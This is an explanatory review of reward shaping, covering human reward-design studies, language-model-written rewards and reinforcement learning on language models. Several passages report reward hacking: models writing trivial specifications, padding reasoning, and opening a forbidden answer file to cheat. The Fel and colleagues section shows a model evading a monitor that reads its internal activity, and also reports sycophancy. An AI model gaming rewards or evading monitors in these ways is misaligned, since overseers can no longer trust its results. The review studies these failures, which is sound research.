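Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 rewards written by participants, all of which encoded the task at least in the easy layouts. For most pairs of algorithms, the rankings of these rewards were nearly unrelated. The highest tau was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, which are both policy gradient methods. One reward kept the agent free of hunger for about 46 steps per episode with DDQN, but for practically none with A2C. The unshaped reward performed best with both PPO and A2C.

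The participants' own choices often showed the same weakness. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had dropped a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant P20, for example, dropped a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and submitted one that gave almost none.

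For the 68% figure, "clearly better" meant an advantage of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, or only four steps per 200-step episode, with at least one of three algorithms. The test also replaced the algorithms and settings that participants had tuned their rewards for. The figure therefore shows that rewards chosen by trial and error often don't carry over to another learner, but many of the 15 participants may have chosen sensibly for the learner they had.

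The 53% is also hard to generalize, because the study covers one small task and, with one exception, students working for an hour. Experienced designers with weeks to work would presumably catch more errors. But most real tasks have more than four numbers to set, and for many of them nobody can compute the best policy or even write down the task metric exactly.

### What comes naturally to people

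Nearly everyone shaped a reward that didn't need it, perhaps because shaping is the easiest way to put knowledge into a learner. *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning* (Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studied 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers with a background in the field. Participants could speed up a Q-learning agent by writing a shaping reward, by simplifying the description of the state, or by writing a function that tells the learner which situations are alike. They had up to 45 minutes for each method. Most found reward shaping the most natural method in a pursuit game and a version of Super Mario, and the three experts' results on these games and simulated soccer agreed.

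The first part of the study, which used only the soccer task, suggests that these methods also differ in how badly they fail. The researchers supplied a basic potential-based shaping reward, and 16 of the students wrote a state description in one session and a similarity function in another.

| What the student wrote | Beat the basic learner during training | Average share of games won during training |
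|---|---|---|
| Similarity function | 12 of 16 | 68.2% |
| Simplified state description | 3 of 16 | 42.7% |
| Nothing (basic learner) | | 60.8% |

The four students whose similarity functions slowed learning still averaged 56.9%, not far below the basic learner. A poor state description did much more damage, probably because it hides differences that the learner can never recover. A similarity function only applies what was learned in one situation to others, and later experience can correct the mistakes. Mistakes in a shaping reward may or may not be correctable. A potential works like a first guess that experience corrects, but no amount of experience would help a learner trained on P25's reward.

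Rosenfeld and colleagues asked participants to make an agent that beat a basic learner, either during training or at the end. Booth and colleagues asked whether the reward still described the task. People may find shaping natural and often speed up an agent's learning with it, yet write the wrong objective about half the time.

Booth and colleagues cite work by Knox and Stone (2015) in which non-experts who trained an agent by giving it feedback also judged one moment at a time, as people writing formulas do. They treated a reward as a comment on what the agent had just done, while the agent treats it as one part of a sum. This approach can work for an animal trainer, who can adjust the rewards along the way.

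Booth and colleagues report that all the self-driving research surveyed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, used the same trial and error to design rewards. They also cite the review to support the claim that shaping without a formal guarantee is likely to change which policy is best.

### What a demand for few, simple terms costs

One response to these errors is to keep rewards simple enough that a person can check them. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) formalised this idea in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their framework, the designer names one or more target policies, and the reward must make one of these optimal. Among the rewards that do, the aim is to find one that balances informativeness and sparseness. A reward is informative if it favours the target policy's actions even when the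 learner looks only a few steps ahead. It is sparse if few states carry any reward, a proxy for being easy to interpret.

These properties conflict because in many tasks a more informative reward has to be nonzero in more states. For example, suppose an untrained learner in a long corridor steps left or right at random, but can only step right from its starting cell. It takes d² steps on average to get d cells away. If the only reward is 100 cells from the start, the learner needs about 10,000 steps to find it. With an additional reward at every tenth cell, it finds the first after about 100 steps.

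Counting rewarded states is an imperfect measure of how easy a reward is to understand. The navigation term in Pokémon Red gives rewards at thousands of coordinates, but "a small reward for each new place" is easy to understand. P25's reward had only four numbers and was still wrong. The formal approach also assumes that the designer can specify a good policy in advance, and someone trying to help an agent that has stopped improving often can't.

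### Letting a language model write the reward

Designers could also hand the trial and error to a program. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4, a language model that can write code, in a loop with five steps:

1. Give the model a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available quantities, such as positions and speeds.
2. Have it write 16 reward functions as short programs.
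3. Train a policy on each one that runs, and score the policies with the task metric.
4. Take the best reward and summarise in text how each of its terms and the task metric changed during training.
5. Return that summary to the model, ask for 16 improved versions, and repeat.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, so the method could try up to 400 rewards.

Eureka wrote rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a ball to handling objects with two hands. Its rewards did better than the benchmarks' own shaped rewards, written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, on 83% of the tasks. The average improvement was 52% on a scale that measures progress relative to the human-written reward. Others had tuned the training settings for the human-written rewards, which should have given those rewards an advantage.

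The comparison favoured the language model because Eureka could make many attempts and chose its final reward by the same metric that later decided the comparison, while each human-written reward stayed as the benchmark supplied it. Nobody knows how many versions the human designers had tried or how much computing power they had. The result shows that a language model with a fast simulator and a reliable score can write better rewards than those experts publish, but it doesn't show that the model reasons better about rewards than they do. Eureka also keeps the learning algorithm fixed throughout the search, so if rewards overfit as easily as Booth and colleagues found, some of the rewards it selects may do poorly with another algorithm.

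The rewards are programs with named terms, so in principle a person can read them, but an example in the paper shows that the names need checking. One of its three terms, called an angular velocity penalty, applies when an object turns faster than 0.5. The penalty is 0.2 just above that speed but shrinks to about 0.016 at a speed of 1, so faster spins are penalised less, the opposite of what the name suggests. The loop keeps rewards that score well, even if their terms don't do what their names say.

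### Adding a look at the behaviour

Eureka automated diagnosing failures, rewriting the reward and retraining the policy, but not watching the robot. Its language model received numbers about each reward term and never saw what the robot did. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) automated the watching as well.

Their system uses GPT-5, which can process images as well as text. It splits an instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each with a term for every subtask. After training, it reviews images of each policy's attempts, scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done, and explains the scores. It then revises the subtask list and the reward, and repeats the cycle for five rounds.

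In one task, a simulated humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact, and push it to a goal. With a reward from Eureka's method, the robot kicked or threw the package, which counted as a success because the test measured only the package's final position. With the new system, the robot at first leaned on the package with its torso. The image analysis detected weak hand contact, so the revised reward multiplied the forward-motion term by a score for the hand with less contact. The robot then received that part of the reward only when it used both hands.

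Lee and colleagues compared the system with the human-written rewards from two benchmarks and with Eureka's method, which they reran using GPT-5 and the same computing budget. In the table below, "success" is the score on the benchmark's own test, and "alignment" is GPT-4.1's rating of how well videos of the robot match the instruction. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
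|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka's method | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, shaped | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the human-written rewards on the humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08, but its results for the individual tasks average to the figures in the table.)

Both automated methods beat the human-written rewards on average, though not on every task. The human-written reward succeeded 99% of the time at stacking one cube on another, compared with 67% for the new system's reward. But only the new system ever inserted a charger into its socket.

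The alignment scores are less reliable because they depend on the language model that assigns them. In one of the humanoid tasks, a basketball layup, the new system's policy never made a basket but received a perfect alignment rating of 1.00. The rating model had been instructed to reserve that rating for videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Eureka's method made the basket in a third of attempts and received 0.50. Without this task, the average alignment on the other three is 0.60 for the new system and 0.46 for Eureka's method, which reduces the new system's lead from 0.23 to 0.14.

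Lee and colleagues attribute the missing baskets to the rewards for catching the ball, which they say discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. Generous rewards for the early stages held back the pick-and-place robot described earlier in much the same way. The explanation would apply equally if a human had designed the rewards.

On two of the tasks, the system succeeded 20% of the time when it could try one reward per round, and always succeeded when it could try eight. Its advantage over a single careful attempt therefore comes largely from trying many rewards and discarding most of them. A full search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours of computing on an advanced graphics processor.

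### When can anyone tell which reward is best?

Both systems assume that a reward that scores well is a good one to use throughout training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in their preprint *RHYVE*. Their method pauses training, copies the learner, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compares the copies on the task metric. Because all the copies start from the same point, differences in earlier luck can't affect the comparison.

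On a simulated robot-arm task where success is rare, early comparisons of candidate rewards were unreliable. At the first checkpoint, after 500 units of training, repeated comparisons had the same winner only half to three-quarters of the time, and the margins were mostly tiny. From checkpoint 1,000, comparisons with the longest trial runs gave the same winner every time. A weak learner seldom reaches the states where the rewards differ, so testing them on such a learner gives a designer little information about which will be best later.

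This suggests starting with a dense reward and later switching to one closer to the task. Using rewards that people had written, Wu and colleagues compared two such schedules with training on the second reward throughout, in eight runs each:

| Schedule | Average peak success | Average success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Second reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Switch after 50 units of training | 0.389 | 0.163 |
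| Switch after 100 units of training | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The evidence for the early switch is weak. Runs without a switch peaked anywhere between 0 and 0.69, and the difference in peaks could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Learners that never switched but had extra training, to match the resources used by the comparisons, reached a peak of 0.339, although they too lost nearly all of it by the end. Elsewhere in the preprint, what appears to be the same switch at 50 averages a peak of only 0.185, also over eight runs.

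The best switch also came long before the comparisons became reliable. Wu and colleagues report that they selected the schedule from comparisons in three trial runs and fixed it before testing it on other runs. But the earliest comparison they list for this task comes at 500 units, so it is unclear how they used the comparisons to choose a switch at 50. Methods that picked rewards automatically during training reached peaks of only 0.05 to 0.11, worse than never switching.

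The results with language-model rewards were even less uniform. The switch at 50 raised the average peak from 0.211 to 0.639 for one set of generated rewards, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for another. In the runs reserved for choosing a schedule, not switching looked better for the second set, and the preprint gives two different scores for not switching in later runs, 0.298 and 0.125. On a cube-stacking task, every schedule failed almost completely. Wu and colleagues claim only that their method can help when there are a few candidate rewards and different rewards suit different stages of the task.

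The study's warning about comparisons is more useful than its schedule. If the ranking of rewards changes with the learner's skill, as well as with its algorithm and discount factor, then no single reward is always best for a task. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to specify the task and another to suit the particular learner. This advice applies equally when a language model writes the second reward.

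### Whose knowledge is in a generated reward?

A language model that writes a reward still depends on human knowledge, and not only from the person who asks for it. The model builds its terms from quantities that the simulator's programmers chose and named, such as "fingertip position". Someone also had to define success, and Eureka searches for rewards that score well on that person's test, even when the resulting behavior is throwing a package.

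In the prompt, Lee and colleagues also give the model lessons that reward designers learned from earlier failures: reward continuous progress, scale every term to between 0 and 1, and give a large reward for success only once.

The rest comes from the model's training text and is hard to trace. Ma and colleagues point out that their benchmarks became public around or after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so its training text probably contained little about those tasks. The 2026 comparison lacks this protection. Both of its benchmarks came out in 2024 and GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the model's training text may have included the rewards that its own were compared against.

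The package task shows how such background knowledge can enter a reward unnoticed. The instruction was to maintain contact with the package and push it, with no mention of hands. The language model added hand contact when it broke the instruction into subtasks, and later tightened this to continuous contact with both hands. Most people would probably agree with that requirement, but a warehouse owner who didn't mind the robot using its torso would have paid for several rounds of training to remove a behaviour that met the instruction and had already delivered the package.

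## Does reward shaping help when the learner is a language model?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the usual terms apply here. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete, and it is usually not discounted.

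For many tasks, a simple program can score the finished answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution to a maths problem or running the model's code against tests. This reward is hard to dispute, but it is as sparse as one given only for winning a game.

### Learning from a group of answers

GRPO, one of the two most common training methods, compares answers with one another. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the method calculates for each one

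advantage = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, direct calculation gives these values for a group of 16:

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
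| 1 | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.9 |
| 16 | 0 | |

When all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This plateau lasts as long as the model's chance of a right answer stays near zero. The model also learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

A shaping term can help only if it makes answers in the same group score differently. A potential-based term can't do this because, without a discount, its rewards add up to −Φ(prompt) for every complete answer. All the answers in a group share a prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes the term entirely. Any shaping term that does have an effect therefore isn't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged.

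Dividing by the standard deviation causes a less obvious problem. Suppose all 16 answers are wrong, but one earns 0.01 from a shaping term. Its advantage is 3.9, the same as if it were the only right answer. A small weight keeps the shaping term from outweighing correctness when some answers in the group are right, but it doesn't limit the term's influence when all of them are wrong.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, gives an example of this. In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When it couldn't write a working program, the copies were probably the only answers with a positive reward, and the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it still used the existing software library for the hardest operations. They therefore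 gave zero reward to any answer that called the library's ready-made functions.

### Format, language and length

A format reward is a reward for presenting an answer in a required form. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used one to train a model called R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. The researchers didn't reward any particular way of reasoning, because they suspected that human patterns would limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers also became longer, and it increasingly checked and revised its work.

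A language model can improve a great deal with hardly any shaping. But R1-Zero started from a pretrained model that already solved about one problem in six, so many of its groups of sampled answers probably contained at least one correct answer from the beginning.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. DeepSeek changed the goal on purpose, so the lower performance was an accepted tradeoff rather than the result of a specification error.

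A length penalty subtracts a little reward for each extra token, to save computing time or discourage padding. With GRPO, its effect depends on the other answers in the group. If some are right and some wrong, a small penalty matters little. If all are right or all are wrong, they differ in reward only by length, so the model learns to prefer the shorter ones. This makes correct answers briefer, as intended, but it also teaches the model to give shorter wrong answers to questions that may need more thought. A developer can avoid the second effect by applying the penalty only to correct answers.

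### Credit for passing some of the tests

Code usually comes with many tests, so the obvious way off the plateau is to reward the fraction of tests a program passes. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this pass-rate reward with a pass/fail reward, given only when a program passes every test. They kept everything else the same, trained for 768 steps, and measured the percentage of new problems that a model solved in one attempt and in 16.

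| Starting model and method | One attempt, pass/fail | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, pass/fail | 16 attempts, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

The pass-rate reward did not improve final performance. With 16 attempts it scored lower in all four comparisons, although a gap of two percentage points is only about eight of the 403 test problems. It did speed up early training in the main GRPO experiment. This advantage was weaker with RLOO, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies differences between partly correct programs while fully correct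 ones are rare.

The pass-rate reward made finer distinctions between programs. Of the groups in which rewards differed, 77.5% contained at least three different values. But the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force program may pass many tests and have no way of being improved to pass the rest, while a program with one small mistake may fail most of them. Partly correct programs in the same group can also push the model in different directions, so that their effects largely cancel.

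Partial credit can still make a large difference when the model never succeeds at all. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of invented puzzles in which the model writes a program that accepts strings of coloured symbols containing a given sequence. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, never solved one, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. The study compared three rewards:

- **Pass/fail throughout:** the model made no progress.
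- **Pass rate throughout:** it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
- **Pass rate, then pass/fail:** for about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving practically the whole family.

The long wait is easier to understand given that each training step sampled 768 programs. If one in a thousand passes every test, about half of the steps include a complete success, which GRPO reinforces strongly because the rest of its group failed. The warm-up only had to make success rare instead of practically impossible. Staying with the pass-rate reward would have kept reinforcing programs that passed most tests but not all.

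Li and colleagues also tried switching to pass/fail after a third of training, and got almost the same results as with pass/fail throughout. The two findings are probably compatible, because Li and colleagues' model could already solve most of the training problems and so needed little help finding a first success. *RL Grokking Recipe* does report that a short warm-up makes learning faster and smoother even when the model occasionally succeeds, but this concerns the speed of learning, not the final level of performance.

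Even with the warm-up, the pass rate on a harder family of puzzles rose only modestly before levelling off, and the model never solved a single puzzle. Training on easier puzzles first was another way off the plateau, but only when those puzzles prepared the model for the target family. Puzzles about matching patterns did this, but equally difficult puzzles about treating colours as binary numbers did not.

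Other researchers have tried to make partial credit a better measure of progress. *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests a program passes before its first failure and squares the fraction, so a program that passes only the first half of the tests receives 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) gives at most about 0.1 for partial success and 1.1 for passing every test. When a group of answers includes a complete success, this gap keeps training directed at passing every test. If no answer in the group passes every test, a method that divides by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences in partial credit again.

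*CodeLift* (2026), a study of models that repair software, instead changes how much each test counts toward the reward. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gives little weight to a function that only a few tests cover, and it made training collapse early. *CodeLift* gives no weight to tests that every sampled repair passes and more weight to groups of tests that few repairs pass. *Beyond Binary* (2026) likewise found that uncalibrated partial credit can be harmful, and that weighting tests by difficulty is not enough because many similar tests can still dominate the total.

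### SpecRL and the empty specification

In *Reinforcement Learning with Negative Tests as Completeness Signal for Formal Specification Synthesis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model has to write the description of what a program should do, whereas a test suite is usually a description written by someone else. Their system, SpecRL, works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model receives a finished program and adds a specification, along with hints that help the verifier find a proof.

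A true specification can still rule out very little. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, "the result is at least as large as every number in the list" is true, but it would also accept 100 as the answer for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. An empty specification is the easiest to prove. *Re:Form* (2025), an earlier project on the same task, found that rewarding verification alone raised the share of specifications that verified but lowered their quality, because the model left out whatever it couldn't prove.

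SpecRL measures what a specification rules out. Before training, the researchers run each program on several inputs and have a language model change the outputs to wrong but plausible ones. In the example above, the correct output of 5 becomes 14 (the sum of the list), 100 or 3, and an empty list returns 99 instead of −1. A good specification rejects all of these. The reward has four stages, and an answer that fails one stage earns nothing from the later ones:

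1. 0.05 if the answer contains a readable program with a specification.
2. 0.15 if it compiles.
3. 0.30 if it verifies.
4. Up to 0.50, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

For non-empty lists, the weak specification above rejects only the 3, so it earns 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625. A specification that fully describes the result earns 1.

The first three stages create a local optimum. A specification containing only "true" compiles and verifies, so it would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. Even if every serious attempt compiled, and every one that verified also rejected all wrong outputs, 37.5% of them would have to verify for their average reward to reach 0.50. Before reinforcement learning, the models' specifications verified only 1% to 5% of the time on the study's test programs, which are harder than the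 training programs. As in the corridor, small steps from the trivial specification towards serious attempts lower the average reward.

Huang and colleagues therefore gave zero reward to trivial specifications, including ones that can never apply to any input. They report that without this rule the model quickly collapsed to such outputs. With the rule, a failed attempt now earns more (0.20) than a trivial specification that passes verification. A second rule gives zero to answers that alter the program or make the verifier assume what it should prove.

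The rule only covers specifications that the researchers recognise as trivial. The specification "The result is at least −1" is true of the program in the example but rejects none of the four wrong outputs. If the rule doesn't cover it, it would earn 0.50, which is still more than a serious attempt that fails. In that case, only the fourth stage would reward the model for writing a stronger specification.

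The researchers tested the fourth stage and the verification stage by removing them one at a time. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 232 programs from a separate, harder collection.

| Reward used in training | Specifications that verify | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| All four stages | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 4.2% | 19.1% |
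| Without the verification stage | 1.6% | 29.4% |

Removing the verification stage produced by far the best score for rejecting wrong outputs and the worst for verification. Huang and colleagues think these specifications may describe the programs better but are too hard to prove. Some may also be false. Every test in the fourth stage is an output that the specification should reject, so without the verifier, a specification that rejected everything, including correct outputs, would get a perfect score. The ablation didn't remove the zero-reward rule, so the evidence for that rule is the researchers' report of the collapse.

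The model also kept learning from a graded reward after it had stopped learning from a pass/fail one. The researchers trained comparison models with a reward in the style of *Re:Form*, which replaces the fourth stage with full credit for any specification at least as strong as a reference version. In one program that searches a list for a name, this reward gave full credit to a specification that handled a match properly only in the first position, while SpecRL's specification covered every position. With the largest model (seven billion parameters), SpecRL's specifications rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, compared with 17.6% for the pass/fail version. Few specifications verified under either reward: 10.4% with SpecRL and 7.8% with the pass/fail version.

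The same weakness can also appear when the specification is given and the model writes the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a task whose specification required only a non-negative result, so a program that always returned the same number could satisfy it. During training, the model's outputs quickly became short and alike.

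### Second attempts that change nothing

Shaping also helped in an older case, where training stalled for reasons unrelated to rare success. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Kumar and colleagues, trained models to answer a question and then try again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of maths problems right on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second.

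Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but not the difference between them. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it almost unchanged. On the training problems, this gets as much reward as real correction does, so the reward didn't favour learning to correct. Once the model stopped changing its answers, it stopped producing examples of successful correction.

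Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. It first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's behaviour, which keeps the two attempts from becoming copies. It then trains both attempts with a bonus for progress,

α × (reward for the second answer − reward for the first answer)

The researchers recommend a value of α above 1. With α = 2, the totals for a pair of answers are:

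| First answer | Second answer | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus is a change in a score, like a potential-based term, but nothing cancels it at the end, so it can change which behaviour is best. If the total counts towards training both attempts, a model could earn the most reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The trained model didn't do this on the maths problems, where its first answers improved to 60.0% and its second to 64.4%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a different model's first answers fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a drop small enough to be chance, while its second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

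Much of the gain in maths came from the model changing right answers to wrong ones less often. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The model improved more at fixing its mistakes on the programming problems, where the share it corrected nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

### Rewarding the steps

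SCoRe could check both answers against the truth, but a long piece of reasoning usually offers nothing to check each step against. Developers who want to reward the steps generally train a second network, a process reward model, to judge them. Its training labels may come from people, or from a program that continues the reasoning from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Yang and colleagues report that one comparison found the automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

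DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the three reasons given in DeepSeek's report. A step is hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so it needs repeated retraining. Reward hacking is also why DeepSeek avoided learned judges of final answers on reasoning tasks. It did use a learned preference reward for general questions, where no rule can check the answer. But it used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, because it had found that longer use may lead to reward hacking.

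*Stop Summation* (2025) describes what such hacking looks like. Adding up the rewards for all the steps made the model write more steps about how to think and fewer that tried to solve the problem, so its answers looked careful but made no progress. Talking about a method probably carries less risk of a visible error than doing a calculation. A change in how answers were compared happened to penalise having many steps, and the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, training collapsed at step 365.

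To address this, the paper values a piece of reasoning by its worst step instead of by the sum of its steps. Adding harmless steps then earns nothing, much as going back and forth earns nothing when a bonus is given only for the first arrival.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques similar to human ones. Rewarding the model for covering the points in the human critique led it to write far too many critiques. A more balanced measure of similarity worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses grew extremely long, and the reward for the critiques rose while the reward for the final judgement fell. The researchers then instructed the program that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

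Some later work keeps the step rewards but ties them to a result that a program can check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a code-generation method in which the result of running the code determines whether the reasoning can earn a reward. SpecRL similarly withholds its fourth stage until the specification verifies. Reasoning that looks good but ends in failure then earns nothing, though padding before a correct answer can still earn a reward.

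*FLARE* (2026) addresses DeepSeek's doubts more directly. It trains coding models on long tasks and adds step rewards from a language model to the usual pass/fail reward. With the same starting model, data and training budget, the combination beat pass/fail alone on all four of its coding benchmarks, by 2.8 percentage points on one of them. This shows that learned step rewards can help, but a better score at one training budget doesn't settle DeepSeek's objection, which was about what happens as training scales up.

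### Penalising signs inside the network

A weakness of rewarding only the final answer is that any method of reaching it earns the same reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such training encourages models to guess an answer and then check whether it fits, since this is always better than giving up. The paper suggests penalising the process as well, but doesn't test either idea.

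Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use a model's internal representations to penalise how it reaches an answer. In their main test of this method, Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range containing the target and forbids the model to open a second file that gives the exact value. A solution earns a reward of up to 1, which depends on the number of attempts but not on whether the model opened the file.

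The researchers first find a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes forbidden actions from permitted ones. For each attempt at the task, they take the strongest signal along this direction, compare it with those from the other 31 attempts in the group, and subtract a multiple of the result from the reward. They shrink the penalty when the task rewards in a group hardly differ, so it can't dominate the reward as a length penalty can.

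Without the penalty, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. With the penalty, the cheating nearly stopped within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated worked in only one of three runs.

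"Honest" here means only that the model didn't open the file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could also earn full reward by learning that pattern. Opening the file is easy to detect from a log, but the study's baselines don't include a plain, readable penalty for it, so it is unclear how much the internal signal added on this task.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened this file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the number task, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. After training with the penalty, it opened the file in at most 0.4% and solved 48% to 71% honestly. A penalty written for the first task's file would not have applied to the second, so this result is better evidence that the internal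 signal captured something general.

A model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. Fel and colleagues tested the original detector on a fixed set of earlier attempts, where random guessing would score 50%. When training could directly adjust the internal activity that the detector read, the detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%. When the penalty affected only which attempts the model learned from, accuracy stayed at 87% to 90%. In both cases a newly fitted detector scored 97% to 98%, so the information remained in a changed form. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can similarly hide a fault instead of removing it.

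Like the MineCLIP reward for Minecraft, the internal signal is not a human-readable term. Like any other reward, it can also have side effects that need care. When the researchers used a similar score as the only reward to discourage harmful answers, one model's harmfulness rating fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the share of safe questions it answered also fell, from 98% to 80%.

Penalising individual answers did little against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers studied a model that picked up this habit from training on pairs of better and worse answers, although fewer than 1% of those answers looked sycophantic. The penalty reduced the habit only about as well as training more weakly did, with a similar loss of the intended benefits. The researchers had more success penalising how much the model's preference between two answers depended on its internal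 direction for sycophancy. The habit seems to have come from the data as a whole, so there was little to penalise in any single answer.

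## How can a shaping term be tested and kept from replacing the goal?

Fel and colleagues knew that their penalty had stopped the cheating because they counted how often the model opened the forbidden file, a count that was not part of the reward. Any training run with a shaping term needs a separate measure like this, because the training reward also rises when an agent earns reward from the term without getting closer to the goal.

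### Scoring without the term, and training without it

The simplest safeguard is to train the agent on the shaped reward but score it on the task's own reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) does this in six small problems. In one, the agent earns extra reward during training for being near a good rock or a drop-off zone, but the evaluation uses only the original sparse reward. An agent that waited beside a good rock would do well in training but gain nothing from it in evaluation.

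This check is only as reliable as the task metric. For example, the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle passed the task's own test. The designer also can't tell from a poor score which term caused it.

A designer can test a shaping term by removing it and retraining, or by retraining with it at several weights, as Pleines and colleagues did in Pokémon Red. If the task metric barely changes without the term, the designer can delete it and close a possible loophole. If a modest change in weight produces quite different behaviour, the term probably conflicts with the task. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) also includes a run trained on the shaping terms alone, which shows the behaviour those terms produce without the task reward.

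These comparisons take a lot of computation, because each setting needs several runs to separate an effect from luck. A shaping term's effect also depends on the rest of the task. In Pokémon Red, testing the healing term with only one starting creature would have misled the designer.

### Paying once

Letting the learner collect a bonus only once limits how far the bonus can distort the goal. Suppose success earns 10, some policy always succeeds, and the one-time bonuses add up to at most 3. A policy with an average task return below 7 can't reach 10 even if it collects every bonus, so the best policy in training must have an average task return of at least 7. Even a small bonus has no such limit if the learner can collect it repeatedly. The limit applies only to the best policy, though, and a learner may still collect the 3 in bonuses and get stuck there.

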